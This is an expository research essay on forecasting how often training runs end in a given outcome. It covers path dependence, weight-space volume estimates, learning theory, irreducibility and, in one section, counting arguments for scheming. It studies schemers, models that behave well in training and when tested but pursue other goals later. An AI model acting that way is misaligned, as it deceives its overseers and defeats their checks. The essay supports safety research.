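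The other commenter offered to take the opposite side of the bet and gave an example that anyone could reproduce on a website. A two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learns to separate two groups of points. Adding L1 regularisation, which penalises the total absolute size of the weights and so pushes many of them towards zero, changes the boundary the network draws between the groups. The commenter applied the penalty for only about the first 100 steps, and the resulting boundary lasted for at least 5,000 more steps without it.

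The commenter then supposed that 99.9999999999999% of random starts lead to the same end state, so that only one start in 10¹⁵ is an exception. The commenter put this at about 50 bits, which is right, because an event with a probability of one in 2ⁿ corresponds to n bits and log₂(10¹⁵) is about 49.8. The commenter argued that a simple nudge, such as those 100 steps of regularisation, can easily supply 50 bits of pressure and bring about the rare result.

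The 50 bits measure how rare the result is when only the seed varies. Finding it by trying new seeds would take about 10¹⁵ runs on average. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion values, and the chance that any of them works is about four in a million. Adding a penalty for 100 steps takes only a line or two of code, but it creates a different recipe, under which the result might be nearly certain.

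The first commenter replied that the two of them probably had the same model of training but were using the phrase "path dependence" differently. The commenter thought a deliberate push of 50 bits could very probably move a network to another end state, but wouldn't call that path dependence, because the path makes almost no difference over the distribution of runs that the training process actually produces. Both accepted that nearly all seeds of such a recipe would give the same result and that a changed recipe could give a different one, but they disagreed about which set of runs the term should cover.

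The figure of one in 10¹⁵ is an illustration, and no practical number of ordinary runs could confirm it. Jordan trained 60,000 runs for each version of the CIFAR-10 recipe. If all 60,000 runs of one version ended in the same class, the 95% upper limit on the share of exceptions would be about 3/60,000, or one in 20,000, which is roughly 14 bits. Reaching 50 bits, the equivalent of one in 10¹⁵, would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ runs without an exception. The website example doesn't establish the figure either, since nobody counted how often ordinary runs produce the unusual boundary.

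Another comment took the middle position that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. It cited McCoy and colleagues' hundred BERT models, which scored almost alike on ordinary examples but differed on examples with the subject and object swapped.

Robert Kirk raised another problem with inferring low path dependence from replication. Finding two runs that behave differently is enough to show that a procedure is path-dependent, but ruling out path dependence requires showing that two models are equivalent on essentially all inputs. Kirk also doubted that machine learning as a whole is either path-dependent or not, and suggested asking the question separately for each training process. Evan Hubinger agreed, and added that developers could then choose how path-dependent to make a recipe when they design it. The evidence from repeated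 runs fits this view better than the idea of a single answer, because runs with different seeds behave alike under some recipes and differently under others.

### When a model affects its own training data

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each word of existing texts, and its guesses don't change which text comes next. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions, so what it does now affects the examples it learns from later. One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* expected this feedback to be the main source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems. The commenter also mentioned methods in which a language model learns from its own written reasoning, which introduce the same feedback. Kirk remarked that in almost any reinforcement-learning paper, different seeds often give quite different results.

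Pólya's urn shows why feedback can have this effect. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with another of the same colour. Drawing red stands for an agent that happens to try one strategy, earns a reward and becomes more likely to try it again. Drawing blue stands for the same process with an equally good alternative. Over many draws, the proportion of red draws settles at a different value in each run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the urn always held one ball of each colour, as with training data that the agent cannot affect, the proportion would approach one half in every run.

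Early draws strongly affect which color ends up in the majority. If the first draw is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority is 75%. If eight of the first ten draws are red, it is about 97%.

The urn often overstates the strength of feedback. A real agent explores, so if one strategy earned more than the other, most runs would eventually find the better one. Even when two goals earn the same reward, feedback doesn't guarantee that runs will differ. The CoinRun agents consistently ran right because something in their training recipe favoured it strongly enough to outweigh early luck.

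### Narrowing the set to one run

The urn also shows how a forecast changes during a run. For a run in which 80% of the draws are red, the table gives each stage's forecast of the final proportion of red.

| Draws so far | Red draws | Expected final proportion of red | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 29 points |
| 10 | 8 | 75% | 12 points |
| 100 | 80 | 79% | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 1.3 points |

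Training a network works the same way in principle. Let θₜ be the run's weights and any running totals the optimiser keeps after t steps. Let pₜ be the share of runs that end in the class of interest, among all the runs that could continue from θₜ as the remaining random choices vary. At t = 0, this is the forecast from the initial weights. At the last step, pₜ is 0 or 1 because only one final model is possible. At the steps in between, pₜ is a distribution forecast about a set of possible runs that shrinks as t grows.

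The average of pₜ over all seeds equals p at every step, so looking at checkpoints doesn't make a recipe seem better or worse on average. The average of pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is the expected Brier score of someone who knows pₜ, starts no higher than p(1 − p), never rises as t grows, and falls to zero. For a single run, however, pₜ(1 − pₜ) can rise. If 5% of a recipe's runs go wrong and a checkpoint shows a sign that raises the chance to 50%, the expected Brier score rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, because the forecaster has learned something important that makes the outcome less certain.

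How early the uncertainty falls depends on the recipe. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that tiny perturbations early in training send otherwise identical runs to different minima of the loss, and that this effect fades quickly. Networks that had already been through a first stage of training reached different solutions only after changes much larger than the usual random effects. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model may still have much to forecast, however, because the hundred BERTs all began from the same pre-trained weights and ended in separate basins. But two networks can reach separate minima and behave alike, so different minima need not mean different outcome classes.

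A developer can estimate pₜ by copying a checkpoint, finishing each copy with a different random order of the remaining data, and counting the results. Ten copies started at the 90% mark take as much compute as one full run, while ten started at the 10% mark take as much as nine. But if the run's outcome was settled before the 90% mark, the late copies will all end the same way. They will show how this run ends, but provide almost no information about how often the recipe goes wrong.

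Reading the outcome from a checkpoint without finishing any copies would take far less compute, and there are some reasons to think it can work. The two runs of van der Wal and colleagues that broke down showed early signs of it in their weights, though nobody knows whether a change of goals would show up in the same way. Stanford researchers had released five seeds each of two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 600 checkpoints. In the comments on the 2022 post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested using these to look for abilities that one model has halfway through training and another lacks, then checking whether the two have converged by the end.

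Nanda also mentioned induction heads as evidence on the other side. These attention heads let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. They form suddenly and at around the same point of training across a range of model sizes and architectures, so forecasting them doesn't require a checkpoint.

A more ambitious way to read a checkpoint uses the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a small training step on one input would change the network's output on another. The kernel can be used to calculate which patterns the network would learn quickly from its present state and which slowly. In the simplest case, a pattern with ten times the weight in the kernel takes a tenth as long to learn. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, because the kernel of a real network changes during training.

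In a 2022 roundup of research on inductive biases, Quintin suggested accepting that limitation and measuring the kernel again at several points in a run. Rough estimates might be enough, because one paper in the roundup had found that such approximations can rank tasks by how hard they are to learn even when they predict a network's performance badly. Interpreting the kernel is harder. It describes patterns in terms such as how rapidly an output varies with the input, and it is difficult to say which of those patterns would make a network deceptive or, in Quintin's example, fond of geese. Quintin had found no paper that measured a trained language model's learning tendencies this way.

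### Modular addition

Modular addition is simple enough to make the translation easy. It is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count restarts after 12. Researchers usually use a clock with a prime number of hours, such as 113, and train a small network on some of the possible sums. The task is best known for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training sums and only much later begins to get new ones right.

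The networks tend to learn the same broad method. They represent each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. To add two numbers they add the angles, using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each possible answer c then gets a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is exactly 1 for the right answer. With only one frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is too close to 1, so the network uses several frequencies. A wrong answer that nearly fits one frequency fits the others badly, so the right answer has the highest total.

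Any frequency k from 1 to 56 would work, and networks trained from different seeds end up using different ones. If each network uses five, there are about 3.8 million possible sets, so knowing the set could provide up to 22 bits of information. If runs are instead classed by whether they get new sums right, nearly every successful run falls into the same class, so knowing the class provides almost no information.

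Symmetry gives part of the distribution without any training. Multiplying every number on the 113-hour clock by 3 keeps every true sum true, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but a network that uses frequency 14 for the new labels uses frequency 42 for the old ones. Random initial weights favour no label over another. As long as the training sums are also selected at random, seeds that lead to frequency 14 must therefore be exactly as common as seeds that lead to 42. Similar multiplications connect every pair of frequencies, so each one appears in 5/56 of runs, or about 9%.

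In a particular run, the initial weights may favor some frequencies over others. The random numbers that represent the 113 inputs contain slightly different amounts of each frequency, and a forecaster can measure those amounts before the first training step. If a stronger start gives a frequency a lasting advantage, these measurements would show which frequencies the network is likely to learn. The seed also determines which sums the network sees and in what order, so the initial weights may not determine the outcome alone. A direct test is to train several networks from the same initial weights on different selections of sums and count how often they learn the same frequencies.

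The timing of generalization may matter too. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference talk, compared networks that grokked with networks whose training and test results improved together, on modular addition and two other tasks. Both groups learned the same features but encoded them differently.

These differences need not affect the answers, since two networks with different frequencies can agree on every sum. They do matter to a researcher who inspects the weights, because a tool that recognises the method by looking for frequency 14 would find it in only about one network in eleven.

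## Forecasting the distribution without training every model

In modular addition, symmetry alone gives the share of networks that learn each frequency, but few training recipes are that regular. For the rest, the dependable method is to train many models and count how many show the outcome of interest, which takes more runs the rarer the outcome is. Researchers can instead measure how much of weight space produces each behaviour, or build a theory of what training does on average. These methods now predict accuracy, loss and a few other summary figures fairly well, but none has yet produced a tested forecast of how many runs end in a model with a particular goal.

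### The price of counting

If a developer trains n models that differ only in their seeds and k of them fall in the class of interest, the estimate of the true share p is k/n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 runs and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. With a true share of 5%, it is 2.2 points, nearly half the share itself. Reducing the error to one point at that share takes about 475 runs.

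Developers can put an upper limit on the true share of bad runs, p, even when they see none in n runs. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 5% after 60 clean runs and about 1% after 300. If one of the 300 runs is bad, the limit is about 1.6%.

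The 3/n limit holds only if the test detects every bad model. If the test detects half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if bad models behave well whenever someone tests them, finding none is no evidence that they are rare.

If a leading model costs $200 million to build, sixty runs would cost $12 billion and 300 would cost $60 billion. If each run takes two months on all the chips a company has, sixty consecutive runs would take ten years. No developer will do this to learn whether fewer than 5% of runs have a given outcome.

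Researchers can train many small models to learn whether a recipe's runs split into clusters and to count the share of runs in each. They can then check a forecasting method against those counts before anyone relies on it. But the shares at one model size may be a poor guide to the shares at another, as they were in the counting and addition experiments.

Fine-tuning many copies of one large model also takes much less compute than training it again, but it samples only the randomness of fine-tuning. Suppose half of all pretraining runs produce a base model that always goes wrong after fine-tuning, and the other half produce one that never does. A developer who fine-tunes a single base model 300 times will find that either 0% or 100% of the copies go wrong, with a very narrow error bar, even though the whole recipe goes wrong 50% of the time.

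### Weighing functions by weight space

The main alternative to counting trained models is to measure how much of weight space each behaviour takes up. Many settings of the weights give the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Some behaviours therefore take up much more of weight space than others. If training tends to land in the larger regions, the sizes of the regions give an estimate of the distribution of outcomes.

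For example, a tiny model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂, and it answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Its only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer yes. The forecaster wants to know how the trained model will answer on (0, 1) and (1, 1).

The weights fit the training example whenever w₁ is positive. If we draw both weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero and keep only the draws that fit, w₂ is also positive in half of them, so the model answers yes to both test inputs. In the other half w₂ is negative, so the model answers no to (0, 1). Its answer to (1, 1) then depends on which weight is larger in absolute value, so yes and no are equally likely.

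Gradient descent gives a different distribution. It changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero in the training example. If w₁ starts positive, the model already fits and training stops. If w₁ starts negative, training raises it in small steps and stops just above zero, where w₁ is almost certainly smaller in magnitude than w₂. If training continues after the model fits, with a loss that keeps falling as the model grows more confident, w₁ keeps growing and the distribution changes again.

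| Answers to (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Every pair of answers counted equally | Random weights that fit | Training, stopped at the first fit | Training, continued much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| no, yes | 25% | 25% | 12.5% | 50% |
| no, no | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| yes, no | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random weights predict two of the four rows exactly for every version of training. The size of their errors on the other two depends on when training stops. Counting each pair of answers equally does worse, because it gives a quarter of the probability to a pair that no model that fits the data can produce.

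Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the same idea on ordinary networks. They use the term parameter-function map for the rule that takes a setting of the weights θ to the function f that the network then computes. If the weights are drawn from the distribution that developers use to initialise a network, each function has some probability P(f) of coming up. Now let S be the training data, and let P(S) be the total probability of all the functions that fit S. The probability of getting f from random weights, given that they fit the data, is

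P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits S, and 0 if it does not.

P_B(f|S) is the Bayesian probability of the function f, which Bayes' rule gives by updating the prior P(f) on the training data S. In principle, it can be sampled by drawing random weights until a draw fits the data, which researchers call guess and check. A forecaster wants P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training ends at f under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method of training on random batches. Summing P_SGD(f|S) over the functions in an outcome class c gives the share p(c). If P_B is close to P_SGD, the forecaster can sum P_B instead, without training a model.

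### A million networks

Mingard and colleagues had to estimate both to find out how close they are. In their main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They identified each function by its answers on 100 test images. This is a form of coarse-graining, which describes a system by a few summary variables and discards the rest. It still leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

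To estimate P_SGD, they trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each as soon as it classified every training image correctly, and counted how often each set of 100 answers came up. For the other experiments they trained between 10,000 and a million networks.

Guess and check would never have finished on 10,000 images, so the researchers estimated P_B using the mathematics of very wide networks. Each output of such a network with random weights is a sum of many small random contributions, so it follows a bell curve. The outputs on a whole set of images follow a joint bell curve, called a Gaussian process, and the architecture determines its correlations. When the loss is the squared error, conditioning this distribution on the training answers takes only linear algebra. The researchers drew a million samples from the conditioned distribution and counted the answers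 as before.

The two counts matched closely. Random weights that fit the data misclassified 1.61% of the test images on average, and trained networks misclassified 1.88%. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the probability under training and 99.96% under random weights. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. For the most common functions, the two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, whereas the average probability across the 10³⁰ possible functions is about 10⁻³⁰.

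Mingard and colleagues estimated that P_B varies by hundreds of orders of magnitude over the functions that fit the data. They could compare these estimates with training results only at the top of that range, because a million runs will rarely include a function with a probability far below one in a million. The claim that the agreement continues at lower probabilities is a conjecture. They found similar correlations for photographs of clothing, film reviews and radar measurements of the upper atmosphere, using plain, convolutional and recurrent networks. Every task had two possible answers, and the test sets had 50 or 100 examples.

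The researchers had to use small test sets because doubling the number of test examples roughly squares the number of runs needed. Going from 100 images to 200 would raise the number of runs from a million to a trillion. They noticed that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a forecaster can multiply probabilities from small test sets to cover a larger one. This shortcut fails when one cause decides many answers at once, as with the BERT models that either did or did not track subjects and objects. The definitions allow a forecaster to include examples that test such behaviour, but the researchers tested on the same kind of data they trained on.

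The agreement also depended on the training settings. With the optimiser Adam, a popular variant of SGD, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the step size lowered it to 2.14%. None of these changes affect P_B, since it does not involve an optimiser. Adam and Adagrad gave nearly identical distributions, while RMSprop and Adadelta gave a slightly different one.

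The largest gap appeared when Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. Random weights that fit the corrupted data had an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 13.4% for trained networks. Functions found by both methods covered 99.3% of the probability under random weights but only 24.3% under training. Their explanation is that regions of weight space normally differ so much in size that the details of the optimiser hardly matter, but random labels make the sizes more equal, so the details begin to matter.

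If a model with the intended goal and a misaligned one occupy regions of weight space that differ in size by a factor of 10⁵⁰, the larger region will probably predict which one training produces. A change of batch size could reverse the result if the regions differ by only a factor of ten.

### What later work found

The volume hypothesis, named in 2022, holds that among all the networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more of weight space than those that generalise badly. Later tests gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024) ran guess and check on at most 32 training examples and found that it generalised worse than SGD. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and mostly supported the hypothesis.

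Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite and the volume of a region is the number of networks in it. A network with N weights has 2ᴺ settings, which is too many to list when N is around 76,000, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists developed for counting the states of a material at each energy.

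The algorithm takes a random walk through the settings and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimated count. It accepts a move to a combination with a higher estimated count less often the higher that count is, so it accepts one time in ten if the count is ten times the current one. It then raises its estimate for the combination it lands on, which discourages the walk from staying there. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates approximate the relative counts. The researchers repeat the process with smaller and smaller adjustments to refine them.

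The table gives their results for the smallest network on handwritten digits. The second column shows the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit the training images perfectly.

| Training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent on all images at once | Gradient descent in small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

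As the training set grew, the gap between random weights and gradient descent shrank from about 30 points to 13.5, or to 6.7 with small batches. It mostly shrank for the other networks and for pictures of clothing too, but for a deeper network on digits, the gap to full-batch gradient descent grew from 8.3 points to 12.6 as the training set went from 300 to 600. The accuracies of the weight settings that fit the training data also clustered more tightly as the data grew. The trend is consistent with what Mingard and colleagues saw at 10,000 images, but the two studies used different kinds of network, and a trend over three training set sizes is weak evidence about models trained on trillions of words.

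The method is also slow. The longest of these calculations took 645 hours on several graphics processors, while a single processor could train the same network hundreds of times in far less time. Pakman and colleagues wanted to understand why networks generalise, and the running time hardly matters for that purpose. But a forecaster who could train the network 300 times would do that instead.

Architecture can determine whether weight space is a good guide to training outcomes. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved this for matrix factorisation, in which a model must recover a hidden table of numbers with a simple structure from a limited set of measurements. The model represents the table as a product of several matrices, much like a neural network without its non-linear steps. Guess and check, which draws random weights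 until some fit the data, got worse as the matrices got wider, until it did no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. It got better as the number of matrices increased, until it was perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout the experiments.

The linear case shows the reason for the width result. Each entry in a product of very wide random matrices is a sum of many random terms, so the entries are approximately independent and normally distributed. Learning some of them therefore gives almost no information about the others. A product of many random matrices is instead dominated by one simple pattern, which suits a target with a simple structure. A forecaster who relied on weight space would have been right about the deep models and badly wrong about the wide ones, and the training loss would not have revealed the error.

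### One in 10 to the 360 million

Counting isn't feasible for a language model, but a forecaster can try to measure the region around one trained model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, did this for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They used KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. They estimated that the probability of random initial weights giving a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

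The method starts at the trained weights, moves in a random direction and records the distance r at which the behaviour has changed by the permitted amount. In N dimensions, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rᴺ over all directions. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which r is 0.001% longer than in another contributes about 10¹³⁵ times as much to the average. A few rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimates by searching more in directions where, judging by the optimiser's records, the behaviour changes slowly. They write that it is still unclear how accurate the estimates are.

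The relative sizes were as the volume hypothesis predicts. The researchers trained one image network normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for poor performance on a separate set of images, so that it fitted its training data but generalised badly. The poisoned network ended up in a smaller region than the normal one. Its region had been the larger of the two for much of the run, until around step 30,000, when its errors on new images began to diverge from those of the normal network.

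Forecasting the share of runs that reach each outcome requires the ratio of two volumes, and a small error in an exponent changes that ratio enormously. An error of one part in a million in the exponent of the Pythia estimate changes the probability by a factor of 10³⁶⁰, while a factor of about twenty in the ratio is enough to raise a bad outcome from 5% of runs to 50%. The estimates are good enough to rank two very different networks, but far too coarse to give odds on two similar ones.

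Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training samples networks exactly in proportion to P_B. But they find it reasonable that the chance of ending up in a given low-loss basin is proportional to the basin's share of the initial distribution, even if training favours some spots within it. They suggest instead measuring the region of initial weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, but leave this to future work. The size of that region is almost exactly the share that a distribution forecast is meant to estimate.

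The size of a region of weight space can also limit errors on unfamiliar inputs. *From SLT to AIT*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, proves a bound for a Bayesian learner that averages over all settings of the weights. Over any n examples, the learner's total error in bits is at most the error of any one setting that predicts well, plus nε, plus log₂(1/v). Here v is the fraction of weight space whose predictions match that setting's within a tolerance ε on every input the learner might meet. The examples can come from any source and in any order, so the bound still holds when the data changes between training and deployment.

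If v is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the learner loses at most 1,000 bits more than the good predictor, apart from the tolerance. An even-odds guess on a yes-or-no question loses one bit, so the bound still allows the learner to guess on about 1,000 such questions after deployment starts, which easily leaves room for a single harmful decision. The proof also concerns an average over weight space rather than one network found by gradient descent, so it suggests but doesn't guarantee that the bound holds for a real training run.

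### Theories of the average run

A theorist can try to calculate what training does instead of asking which regions are large. Following billions of weights individually is impractical, but the combined effect of many neurons can be simple, just as a gas has a simple pressure even though its molecules follow complicated paths.

The best-understood case is a network whose layers are infinitely wide. In the version that theorists call lazy, each weight moves so little that the neural tangent kernel K, the table of how a training step on one input changes the output on another, stays fixed. K is also the same for every seed. If training continues until the squared error is zero, the final output on a new input x is

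f_end(x) = f_start(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f_start(X)),

where X stands for the training inputs, y for their correct answers and f_start for the network's output before training. The only thing that varies with the seed is f_start, whose distribution is a Gaussian process. So this formula is a complete distribution forecast: it gives the average output for any x and the spread around it, and nobody has to train anything.

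The formula also shows where runs will differ. On the training inputs, f_start cancels and every run gives the right answer. On an input that has little in common with the training data, K(x, X) is close to zero, so the network's output stays close to its random starting value, which differs between runs. Real networks trained repeatedly often show the same pattern.

Real networks don't stay in the lazy regime, however. When Mingard and colleagues compared the lazy formula with actual training on the digits task, the formula missed functions that together had about a third of the probability under SGD. It also cannot describe a network whose internal features change as it learns, because the lazy limit assumes that they hardly change.

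In the other version, which theorists call rich, the output layer starts out much smaller, so the weights have to move a long way and the features change. The differences between seeds do vanish in this version as the network gets wider. A sum of n independent contributions, each divided by n, varies by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so making the network four times as wide halves the typical difference in the starting outputs. In the limit, every network's output starts at zero, and the theory describes the neurons as a population instead of tracking individual weights. Very large batches and very small steps remove the randomness from the order of the data in the same way.

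In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) group these limits with several other lines of work under the name "learning mechanics". They want a theory that accurately predicts coarse aggregate statistics in the average case, rather than one that proves worst-case bounds. Much of this work relies on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that practical networks are noisy approximations of infinitely large ones. They describe the hypothesis as neither precise nor proven.

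The loss of a large model on new text follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of weights. Developers already routinely fit that law to small models to forecast the loss of a large one without training it. Theory does not yet explain why the exponents have the values they do, and nobody can reliably calculate them in advance for a realistic model.

Other predictions concern the course of training. When a network trains on all its data at once, its sharpness, which is the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights, tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then stay there. This value is the point at which training becomes unstable on a bowl-shaped loss. If the curvature is λ, each step multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ, and the distance grows when this factor is below −1, or when λ exceeds 2/η. With a step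 size of 0.01, the sharpness settles near 200 whatever the seed. It is less clear why the sharpness rises.

Theory can also help developers choose settings. If they scale the initial weights and step sizes with width in a particular way, the best step size for a small model is nearly the best for a large one, so they can tune the small model and use the same step size for the large one. Theory also describes the order of learning in some models that can be solved mathematically. Networks without non-linear steps learn the stronger patterns in the data before the weaker ones.

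Power-law losses, settled sharpness and transferable step sizes are easy to forecast because different runs of the same recipe give nearly the same value, so the average is a good forecast. When the runs form clusters, the average is a poor forecast because it may be far from every run.

Making a network wider does not necessarily remove the clusters either. Suppose a network can solve its task with either of two equally good features, and that a small lead for one of them doubles every 1,000 steps. In a network 10,000 neurons wide, chance gives one feature an initial lead of about 1/√10,000, or 1%, which grows to full size in between six and seven doublings. In a network a hundred times as wide, the initial lead is 0.1%, and it takes about ten doublings. The wider network takes roughly 3,300 more steps but ends up relying on one feature just as strongly. The lead is exactly zero only in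 an infinitely wide network, where every run uses both features equally. A theory of infinitely wide networks would therefore predict an even blend for agents like the ones that learned to follow either red or green, even though most of the agents with a preference had chosen one colour.

None of the quantities Simon and colleagues list is a learned goal. They place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a level they call psychology, which they say is the farthest from their own theory. Between the two they place mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal circuits of trained networks, which they compare with biology. A theory of training would need a definition of "pursues the coin" in terms of weights and activations before it could predict what share of agents will do so. Even a learned feature, a much simpler object than a goal, has no mathematical definition yet,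 and Simon and colleagues include one on their wish list.

### Counting arguments for scheming

Some alignment researchers have forecast the distribution of goals by argument, without a theory or a count. Evan Hubinger and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have each set out a version of the counting argument for scheming, also called deceptive alignment. In this argument, almost any long-term goal gives a model that understands its situation a reason to behave well in training and pursue the goal later, while relatively few goals lead a model to behave well in training for its own sake. There are therefore many more ways to end up with a schemer than with a model that has the intended goal, so training is more likely to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

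Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming relied mainly on a looser version of the argument. He reasoned that scheming deserves substantial probability because many possible schemers would do well in training and it is unclear why training would avoid them. He estimated a probability of roughly 25% for advanced, goal-directed models that developers train with standard methods. This estimate combines a distribution forecast for a broad family of training recipes with uncertainty about how each recipe behaves.

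Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. The digits experiment by Mingard and colleagues illustrates this. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers on the test images, over half have between 47 and 53 errors, and only about one in 10²⁵ has three or fewer. Someone who counted every function equally would expect a network that fits the training data to do no better than chance on new digits, but the trained networks got about 98% right. Belrose and Pope also objected to picturing a network with a separate slot for its goal, into which training might put anything.

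Hubinger answered that we should count programs or weight settings, not functions. A function that is easy to specify leaves most of a program's bits free, and each way of filling them in gives another program that computes the same function. Goodfire's proof for idealised learners uses the same fact. Under this count, programs that compute simple functions outnumber those that compute complicated ones, and networks should generalise, so the success of deep learning no longer refutes the argument.

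The reply defends the argument in principle but doesn't settle whether its conclusion is true. Suppose there are about a million possible scheming goals, or 2²⁰, and that a schemer takes b more bits to specify than a model with the intended goal. Each extra bit halves the number of programs, so the ratio of schemers to intended models is 2²⁰ to 2ᵇ. The odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer if b is 10, and about 1,000 to 1 against if b is 30. Nobody knows b for any real network, or even its sign. A long-term goal might be shorter to specify than the detailed mixture of values that developers intend, but the reasoning that connects such a goal to good behaviour in training also takes up weights and computation. Carlsmith discusses considerations on both sides.

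Measuring the sizes of the regions would replace the guess about b, but existing methods cannot do this. A schemer and an honest model give the same answers in training and in ordinary tests, so classifying them by their outputs on 100 test images would put them in one class. A forecaster would have to include situations in which a schemer would stop cooperating, and then estimate the ratio of the two regions' sizes to within about a factor of ten. Current estimates for even a small language model may be off by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Even a correct ratio would describe random weights rather than trained ones, and training departs most from random sampling when the regions are close in size.

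The CoinRun agents are a small test of equal weighting. A forecaster who gave the same weight to every goal that earned full reward in training would have expected a variety of agents, but training almost always produced agents that ran right.

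## What irreducibility arguments say about one run

The recipe, seed and hardware together determine the result of a training run, so a single-run forecast has a correct answer before training starts. The difficulty is finding that answer with less computation than the run itself. Some people argue that no future method will do this, based on computational irreducibility, an idea Stephen Wolfram drew from experiments with very simple programs. Mathematicians have proved some versions of the idea, but those versions are too weak to support this conclusion.

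### Wolfram's cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change colour at the same time, following a fixed rule. Wolfram studied a very simple kind, which begins with one row of black and white cells and adds new rows below it. Each new cell's colour depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. These three cells can be black or white in eight combinations, and a rule gives a colour for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

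In rule 110, a new cell is white if the three cells above it are all black, all white, or black only on the left, and black otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, the first six rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, where 1 is black and 0 is white. The pattern soon becomes intricate.

Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes. Class one rules settle into a uniform state, and class two rules into simple repetition. Class three rules produce patterns that look random, and class four rules, including 110, mix order with randomness. A simple formula can predict the first two classes. For the other two, Wolfram claims that no method can find the result with less computation than the automaton performs. He calls such processes computationally irreducible and extends the idea far beyond automata. If he is right, the limit applies to every observer, however intelligent.

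The irreducibility claim is too broad, because some patterns that can look random can be forecast without computing every step. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives rule 90 as an example of class three, Wolfram's category for cellular automata with random-looking behavior. In rule 90, a new cell is black when exactly one of the cells to its upper left and upper right is black. Similarly, 1,024 rows down, a cell is black when exactly one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right is black. A forecaster can therefore compute that row directly from the starting row, without computing the rows in between.

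The question was open for other rules, even to Wolfram. Rule 30 also produces random-looking patterns, and in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the nth cell of its centre column takes effort at least proportional to n.

### What each reading proves

Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, points out that Wolfram never says exactly what counts as a step of computation and gives no formal proof. Tabatabaei Ghomi tries several ways of making Wolfram's claim precise and asks what each would establish.

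The reading of irreducibility that Tabatabaei Ghomi finds closest to Wolfram's own work uses the halting problem. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can imitate any other. Matthew Cook showed that rule 110 is universal, so with the right starting row it can carry out any computation. Wolfram conjectures that every process that doesn't settle down or repeat is universal. Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every machine and every input, whether the machine will ever stop. But Tabatabaei Ghomi notes that many programs could still each give correct answers for a broad range of cases.

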